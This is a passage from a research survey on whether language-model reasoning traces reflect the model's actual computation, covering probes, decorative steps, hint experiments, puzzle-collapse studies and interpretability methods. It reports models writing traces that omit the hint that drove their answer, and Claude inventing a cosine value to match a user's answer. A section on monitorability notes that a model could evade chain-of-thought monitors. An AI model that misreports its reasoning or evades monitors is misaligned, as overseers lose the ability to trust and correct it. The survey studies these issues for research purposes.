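| 50% | 27% | 72% |

When Scalena and colleagues corrupted half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text. Their conclusion that it has little or no influence on the answer is therefore too strong. Their comparison also exaggerates the difference between the text before and after the boundary, because a model with a corrupted first part had no later text from which to recover the correct numbers.

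They also counted sentences that begin with a reflection marker such as "wait", "but" or "check". These sentences were about equally common before and after the boundary, and no marker shifted in the same direction in all three models. So a reader can't tell from a "wait" whether the model's answer is still open.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations at any point in the trace. One multiple-choice question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

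Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. In 215 of those traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These contained 0.020 such moments per step, and the other traces contained more than twice as many, at 0.045. The counts show a looser connection between these moments and uncertainty than the paper describes when it says that they occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe shows large changes of belief.

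The timing is also inconsistent. In R1's traces on general knowledge, reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the written doubt tended to come before the shift. The overall result agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that doubt responds to errors to some extent. It fits the view that doubt is a learned habit that uncertainty makes more likely, and counts against the idea that doubt is only stylistic.

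### Steps with almost no measurable effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for idle steps throughout the trace. These researchers from Northeastern University and Berkeley changed the numbers in one step slightly, forced an answer right after it, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is the average size of the two effects:

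score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. This step matters mainly when the earlier ones are wrong. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

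A revised version of the paper covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Important steps were rare. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, so the decorative steps were not all at the end.

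These figures probably overstate how much of a trace is useless. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards, but not its effect on the text that would have followed. In the invented trace for the 24 game, the line "Wait, fractions are allowed along the way" would barely affect an immediate answer, yet it leads to 8/3 and then to the solution. The line also contains no numbers to alter. Resampling would measure its effect better.

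The score does track how useful a step is to a model reading the trace. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly. But this shows only that the model can reach the answer by reading the remaining steps. It might not have been able to write those steps without the deleted ones.

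Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing that by training a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces, shortened in this way. The model then wrote 488 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 66% reduction, but the token counts give 33%. This model could therefore do without about a third of the text on these problems.

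Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where a model made a correct check but followed its earlier mistakes anyway. Steering the model's activations on the words of the check led it to the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. The steering direction came from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and it increased the model's attention to the check. A search uses its evaluations to choose, so a correct check that the model ignores counts against the search view, much as unused lookahead did in four-in-a-row.

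### Dots in place of words

As with the swapped maze traces, extra forward passes might help a model even if the words have no effect. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested the extreme case, a trace made only of dots, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots between the question and the answer, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

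Dots help only with problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel, such as checking many triples. Every dot is the same, so it cannot carry an intermediate result from one forward pass to the next. Dots therefore do not help with a long calculation in which each step needs the written result of the previous one.

The models also needed special training to use the extra positions, and training on rows of dots alone was not enough. They had to learn from written traces that broke the problem into parts the model could work on in parallel. Ordinary reasoning text, in which each step depends on the last, did not teach them to use the dots. Nothing suggests, then, that a model trained in the usual way would do equally well if someone replaced its trace with dots.

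Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". His experiment supports this as a claim about what transformers can do. It also weakens the retrieval version of the heuristics view, because the dots helped even though they were identical and so contained no reminders.

### When the trace misstates the cause

A trace can also mislead by omission. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, the trace mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. With further outcome-based reinforcement learning,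 the share rose at first but soon levelled off.

These traces omit a cause that demonstrably changed the answer, so they are unfaithful in the ordinary sense. The result does little to distinguish the three views. A hint is an obvious cue for a learned heuristic and a good starting point for a search. People who accept a hint often present the answer as their own work, and a model that simulates them might do the same.

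Lindsey and colleagues observed a related failure inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. They asked it to work out 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. By tracing which internal features contributed to the 0.8, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4, picking the number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

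Here the model is like the student with the answer key. It uses the 0.8 it wrote to reach the 4 that follows, but it got the 0.8 from the user's answer, not by calculating the cosine. Working backwards from a goal is also a standard search technique, but a proper search would then check whether the cosine is 0.8, which the model couldn't do. When the problem instead contained the square root of 0.64, which the same model could work out, it did carry out the calculation it described. So a model may report its method accurately on one problem and invent it on a very similar one.

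### Why harder problems need the trace

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish rationalisation from computation. A trace is rationalisation if it justifies an answer the model reached in some other way, and computation if it carries intermediate results the model needs to reach the answer. A problem that takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows requires computation in the trace, so the trace should matter more as problems get harder.

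Boppana and colleagues tested this by comparing their probes with a second language model that only read the trace. They measured the difference in how quickly the two became more accurate as the trace went on. The difference is large if the probe can predict the answer almost from the start and the second model becomes accurate only later. It is close to zero if both improve together, which suggests that the reasoning model is working the answer out in the text.

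| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Both models worked out more of the answer in the text on harder questions, although the difference was much smaller for gpt-oss-120b. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the full R1 model's answers early in the trace. For the smallest model trained on R1's traces, which has 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

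The early-stopping experiments by Datta and colleagues support the same conclusion. Without any trace, Qwen3-4B lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on mathematics problems with numeric answers. The model could often guess or recall the right option, but it rarely produced the right number without writing out the steps.

Scalena and colleagues instead report that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model family rather than on difficulty. This may be because they dropped the questions that a model could answer without reasoning. That removed most of the easy cases, where Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

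But the trace doesn't keep growing more important as questions get harder. Datta and colleagues also used three harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% |

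On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer stayed the same throughout 39.2% of the traces, but only 5.2% of all answers were right, so most of these early answers must have been guesses that the model never improved on. An early answer can mean that the question was too easy to need a trace or too hard for the trace to help. The trace helps most on questions between these extremes, where the model can make progress but needs more than a single forward pass.

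The heuristics view can't easily explain this middle range if the trace has no effect on the answer or serves only as a prompt, but it can do so more easily if each learned step uses the result of the one before. Search and simulation can both explain why the text matters there, since either would need to store its intermediate results. On easy questions, by contrast, the model seems to recall the answer and then write out a deliberation anyway.

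A trace can also omit what influenced the answer when the question is hard. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned the hints less often on graduate-level science than on easier general-knowledge questions. This is compatible with the argument from serial steps, because a hint supplies the answer, so the model no longer needs a long calculation.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

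OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company does not publish full traces, so the evidence comes from its own tests of monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer who reads the trace can detect what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models. The card also reports significantly lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

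OpenAI writes in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it instructed the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary or unrelated text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. We would expect this from the distinction between rationalisation and computation, because a model can leave out whatever it can work out in a single pass but has to write down the rest in some form. OpenAI's "may" is appropriate, since failing to find hidden reasoning is weak evidence that none exists.

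How much a model has to write down also depends on its architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which reuse the same layers within a forward pass, as Huginn does. If 50 layers allow about 100 serial steps, running them four times would allow about 400 before the model writes a token. A trace could then become optional for problems that once required one, and results from ordinary transformers would underestimate how early such a model can settle on an answer.

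Several safety experts told Fortune that the precedent alarmed them more than the effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI does not. He urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

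## What reasoning training adds, and whether it carries over to new problems

The trace matters most on problems that a model can solve, but not in a single forward pass. Reasoning training makes models much better at these problems. It may teach them a new procedure or when to use skills that the base model already had. The heuristics view predicts the second, since a model can learn when to use a skill entirely by learning to respond to cues. The search view is consistent with either. A base model may have learned from human text how to propose, check and abandon ideas, and training may then have combined these skills into a search.

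The views' predictions differ more clearly for unfamiliar problems. A model that uses a general search procedure should still work when the type of problem changes, while one that relies on learned heuristics should fail when the familiar cues are missing. A model that simulates a thinker should do worst on problems that few people have written about.

### Problems a model can solve with many attempts

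A rise in average accuracy doesn't show that a model can solve anything new, because it may only be solving the same problems more reliably. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each independent attempt, then

probability of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

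Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, its chance is 80% on each of six problems and zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four of the problems.

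*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

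With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning traces behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

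perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

These solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning only makes existing lines of reasoning more likely. This part of the evidence covers just two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely but decisive choices. If the base model gives 995 tokens of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 0.9 and the other five a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if every token had 0.9. Yet the base model would make all five unlikely choices only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

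Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's traces, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something from R1 that the base model could not produce.

### Whether the base model sets a limit

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would eventually take a model past its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, can do so. The order might matter because a model learns little from problems it rarely solves. In DeepSeek's method, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 outputs contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. In all the other groups, every output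 earns the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing from the answers. Practice on easier problems could raise its success rate on the hard ones enough for it to learn from them.

Even if training widens the range of problems a model can solve, the model might not have learned a new procedure. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds on 36% of single attempts. It can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although it has learned no new kind of step. Whether this counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition.

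Some evidence suggests that the gap between models with and without reasoning depends on the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using the same total number of tokens for both models in each pair. On the MATH-500 test, the versions without reasoning roughly matched the reasoning versions when sampled repeatedly, but on puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning versions stayed ahead. This answers Yue and colleagues only indirectly, because neither comparison starts from a base model, and R1 had also learned from written examples of reasoning.

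### Steering a base model at the right moments

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing idea by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. This required a set of directions that each make the base model perform one reasoning behaviour, and a rule for when to apply them.

To find the behaviours, Venhoff and colleagues averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but they allowed at most 50, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of sentence. A language model read 200 example sentences per feature and named that feature's function. Their final lists had 5 to 15 categories. They retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starts, and on average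 93% of the features matched between runs.

They then gave the base model the reasoning model's traces and noted every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained one steering direction that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. A small network learned how strongly to apply each direction.

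In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. Suppose the base model is about to state its answer where the reasoning model would write "let me check". The autoencoder identifies this step as checking from the reasoning model's activations, and the program adds the direction for checking to the base model's activations. The base model then produces the next token itself.

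Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained only by reinforcement learning, the R1-Distill models were trained on R1's traces, and QwQ-32B was trained on written examples and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages on MATH-500 for five of the pairs. The last column shows the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closed.

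| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The Google DeepMind interpretability team, which supervised the work,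 similarly says that a base model can backtrack if forced to write "wait", but is not good at choosing when to do so.

The choice of behaviour mattered. When Venhoff and colleagues applied a random category of behaviour at the usual positions in two of the pairs, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

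The hybrid also gets help with more than timing. The program steers whenever the two models disagree, so an arithmetic mistake can trigger steering as well as a missed chance to backtrack. The reasoning model's disagreement thus signals that the next token may be wrong. The steering could also convey enough information to specify an answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of directions applied to 5% to 12% of tokens cannot do so. In a 500-token solution, 12% is 60 interventions, and a choice among 15 categories at each one could convey over 200 bits, far more than a numerical answer contains. The experiment with random categories is better evidence than their argument.

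Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On grade-school problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model's 71.5%. Yue and colleagues report that base models without examples in the prompt often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses, which a little steering might prevent. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the hybrid closed 94% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49% on a held-out set of competition problems. Reinforcement learning may have taught this model something besides timing, which would show on the harder problems.

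The result fits the policy version of the heuristics view well, since the trained model contributes something like a rule for choosing the next type of step. But it doesn't exclude search, because a search built from moves the base model already has would give the same scores. The autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations but doesn't show how the model computed them, so the signal to backtrack could come from two failed attempts in a row or from a comparison with an untried option.

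### Habits that training builds on

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, the base model's habits should affect how much it gains. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues explore this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which, according to Venhoff and colleagues, identifies four behaviours shared by expert humans and strong models: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A model that never checks its results is never rewarded for checking, so training cannot reinforce the habit. Kim and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since a Llama model learned faster after being trained on dialogues with failed attempts and recoveries.

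The behaviours that reasoning training amplifies, however, are not the ones that best predict success, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. The advantage of reasoning models is often that they recover better from mistakes. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models that had made at least one detected mistake still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models that had. When neither kind of model made a detectable mistake, both were right 96% to 99% of the time.

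This looks more favourable to self-correction than Kang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly improves first answers. The two are compatible, because a model can recover from a mistake in its working before it writes any answer.

The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of problem. On LogiQA2, a test that *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered from failures more often than the reasoning models and scored higher overall. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. On more complex problems, longer thinking could hurt performance. This fits poorly with the simulation view, since a model whose strength comes from simulating people might be expected to do well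 on questions about people.

### Puzzles that grow while their rules stay the same

The best-known test of whether reasoning carries over makes a puzzle longer without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* used four such puzzles, and a program checked every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

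The Apple researchers tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's traces, with 25 samples for each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

| Puzzle | Where accuracy collapsed | Moves in the shortest solution |
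|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | About 7 to 9 disks | 127 to 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Near the collapse, the models also began to write shorter traces, although most had plenty of tokens left. A search program that hasn't found a solution would normally keep searching until it reached its limit. QwQ-32B wrote hardly more for ten questions than for one. In both cases, the model may have learned to stop at a familiar length.

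In another experiment, the researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They still collapsed at about the same point. This is often treated as the most damaging finding, but it also limits what can be concluded about search from the experiment. If the models had failed because they could not find the right moves, the algorithm should have helped. They seem to have failed at carrying out a long series of steps accurately, and any account of the trace has to explain that failure.

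### Output limits, impossible puzzles and small errors

The paper drew several replies. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the design of the experiment had caused the collapse. It correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong on unsolvable puzzles. The Apple researchers removed these cases. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds, because the models already failed at three pairs, which does have a solution.

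The limit on output length doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, contrary to Lawsen's second objection. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at roughly 10 tokens per move, while a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves. In a corrected version of the comment, Lawsen accepts this and suggests instead that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. Models do sometimes cut answers short, and one wrote that it would stop for this reason. But this can't explain most of the failures, because with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

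Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all attempts succeeded. There were too few trials for firm conclusions, and such programs are common in textbooks, so a model could have recalled one. In *REPOT* (2026), newer models including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for the same four types of puzzle and solved 81% to 86%. Writing a program tests whether a model can state a procedure, but it doesn't require the model to follow that procedure for hundreds of steps, as listing the moves does.

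Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for collapses on long, repetitive tasks. In their account, attention is slightly inaccurate at every token, and these inaccuracies add up over the text until they push the model to a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, their formula becomes

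accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)).

The last column of the next table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi, with c as the number of moves and an invented noise rate of 0.0003. The column before it assumes the model makes independent slips, one per 1,000 moves on average.

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
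| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 5% |

A model that follows the right algorithm throughout can therefore go from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy with three extra disks. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects.

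On Raju and Netrapalli's account, an algorithm running on slightly noisy hardware should also collapse abruptly, which weakens the common inference from an abrupt collapse to heuristic pattern matching. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the hypothesis that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, while heuristic pattern matching would collapse abruptly.

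Small errors don't explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost perfectly, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In the Tower of Hanoi, it also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The Apple researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity matters more than length here, as the heuristics view predicts. A simulated thinker might show the same weakness, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a critical article about language models in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

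### Whether newer models still collapse

Utsho and colleagues repeated the approach on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, with models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. Performance still dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and success on one family of puzzles did not carry over to another. However, even an older open model, gpt-oss, reached about 95% on an adapted Tower of Hanoi at its high reasoning setting, so the collapse is not universal.

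None of these studies tests the claim by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. The test would be easy to run because the puzzles and the rules for checking them are public. It should include the unfamiliar River Crossing puzzles as well as the Tower of Hanoi, and forbid the models from using code.

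### The mirage study

Another way to test carry-over is to control everything a model has seen. Researchers at Arizona State University did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained a transformer with only about 600,000 parameters on transformations of short strings of letters, as the blogger Goedecke describes in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*. One operation might move each letter one place along the alphabet, so that A B C D becomes B C D E. The training text combined several operations and included the intermediate strings as a trace.

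The model did well on combinations of operations like those in its training data. When a test combined two familiar operations in an unfamiliar way, the model often carried out a similar combination from training. Its accuracy also fell if the reasoning chain was slightly longer than those in training, or if the prompt contained an extra, meaningless token. A little further training fixed each of these problems, but only for the pattern it covered. The researchers concluded that what looks like structured reasoning can be a mirage produced by memorised or interpolated patterns.

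For this model, the results are strong evidence for learned heuristics, because a model that had learned the operations as general rules could apply them in any order. Goedecke objects to extending this conclusion to large reasoning models. The task is to follow fixed instructions, with no choice between approaches and no reason to backtrack. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi once the algorithm is in the prompt. The model is also thousands of times smaller than even a modest reasoning model, and may be too small to learn the operations separately from their combinations.

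The objection about size has some independent support. In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, the content of the trace made little difference to small models trained from scratch, but it mattered for a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Goedecke's further argument, that reasoning depends on human phrases such as "wait", is weaker, because models of several sizes do nearly as well, and sometimes better, when researchers ban these words.

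Goedecke also points out that people rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field. Failure on unfamiliar problems therefore doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning, unless people would have succeeded. This is a fair objection to calling models' reasoning a "mirage", but it doesn't settle which of the three views is right, because a person who relies on templates is also using learned heuristics.

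### New games and open mathematical problems

Models are now also tested on problems that are new to everyone, such as the turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, in which the player has to work out what is going on. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus tended to settle on a false theory and keep acting on it, while GPT-5.5 had more ideas but did not commit to any. In one game, GPT-5.5 named the correct principle, a mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

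We would expect a model that depends on familiar cues to compare a new game to famous old ones. But GPT-5.5 produced the right idea and then failed to recognise its value, which also fits a search that evaluates its options badly. The underthinking studies found the same weakness in older models.

A high score on new puzzles doesn't show how a model got the answers. Quanta Magazine describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles carefully designed to test general reasoning. The models did so partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". To tell a shortcut from a general rule, researchers have to ask the model for the rule or change the puzzle so the shortcut no longer works.

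Shortcuts are less likely to work in mathematics research, because every step of a proof has to hold. The OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, for example, could not simply have retrieved its proof. Kambhampati points out that many of the strongest AI systems use ordinary software to guide the model and check its output, so their successes are weaker evidence of what the model does in its trace. Bubeck says the model produced this proof through its own reasoning, without such software.

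The proof fits more than one of the views. The model might have compared many approaches, or it might have drawn on a very large stock of learned steps and combined some of them in a new way. Bubeck describes the model as "reasoning like a human would", which is close to the simulation view. The full trace could help test these descriptions, but OpenAI released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with Codex, another of its models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many approaches the model abandoned, or what made it return to the one that worked.

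## Interpretability methods that suit each view, and what they miss

Researchers with the full trace behind the unit distance proof would still have to work out which steps mattered and what led the model to write them. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, has many tools for analyzing a single forward pass, but few apply directly to thousands of passes in a row.

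### Why single-pass methods do not transfer

Within one forward pass, the output is a smooth function of the activations. Researchers can calculate how a small change in any activation would shift the probability of the next token, and they can trace the circuit (the chain of components) that carries the effect. They cannot extend this calculation past the point where the program draws a token, because the draw is random and has no rate of change. If a model gives "wait" a probability of 30% and "so" 70%, a small change in the activations might raise the 30% to 31%, but the program still writes only one of the two words, and the rest of the reasoning depends on which one.

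In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described a related difficulty. A circuit for backtracking would need one part for when the model writes "wait" and another for when "wait" is already in the trace. The two parts are closely related, but they are linked through random token sampling and the text.

The length of a trace is another obstacle. A trace of 4,200 tokens in a model with 48 layers involves about 200,000 layer outputs. Researchers could in theory study only a few important forward passes, but the team says it is far from obvious how to do this without losing important information.

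Experiments on the text have problems too. A new continuation often takes a completely different course, so researchers can't compare it with the original line by line. If they edit the trace instead, they may insert a sentence the model would never have written. The model's response then shows how it handles text it didn't write, which may differ from how it uses its own.

The team still considers the problem highly tractable. It treats each sentence as an intermediate state between the question and the answer, much like an activation inside a forward pass, so researchers can measure a sentence's effect by resampling.

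### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Suppose a model is partway through a solution and its next sentence is "Let me convert the number to decimal first." Researchers generate 100 continuations from just before this sentence and 100 from just after it. Of the continuations without the sentence, 42% reach the right answer, compared with 71% of those with it. The effect is 29 percentage points, and its standard error is

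√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 0.067,

or about 7 points. The true effect probably lies between 16 and 42 points. Smaller effects need far more data, and getting the standard error down to 2.5 points would take about 800 continuations on each side. Chance also produces false alarms. In a trace of 144 sentences, about seven would show a difference of more than two standard errors even if no sentence had any effect.

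The comparison can also understate the effect, because the model may replace the removed sentence with another that has the same meaning. If 30 of the 100 continuations without the original sentence contain such a replacement and succeed 71% of the time, the other 70 succeed only about 30% of the time. The idea then raises the success rate by about 41 percentage points.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, deal with this by counting only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the two distributions of answers:

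importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical. The shift between 42% and 71% in the example gives a D of about 0.18.

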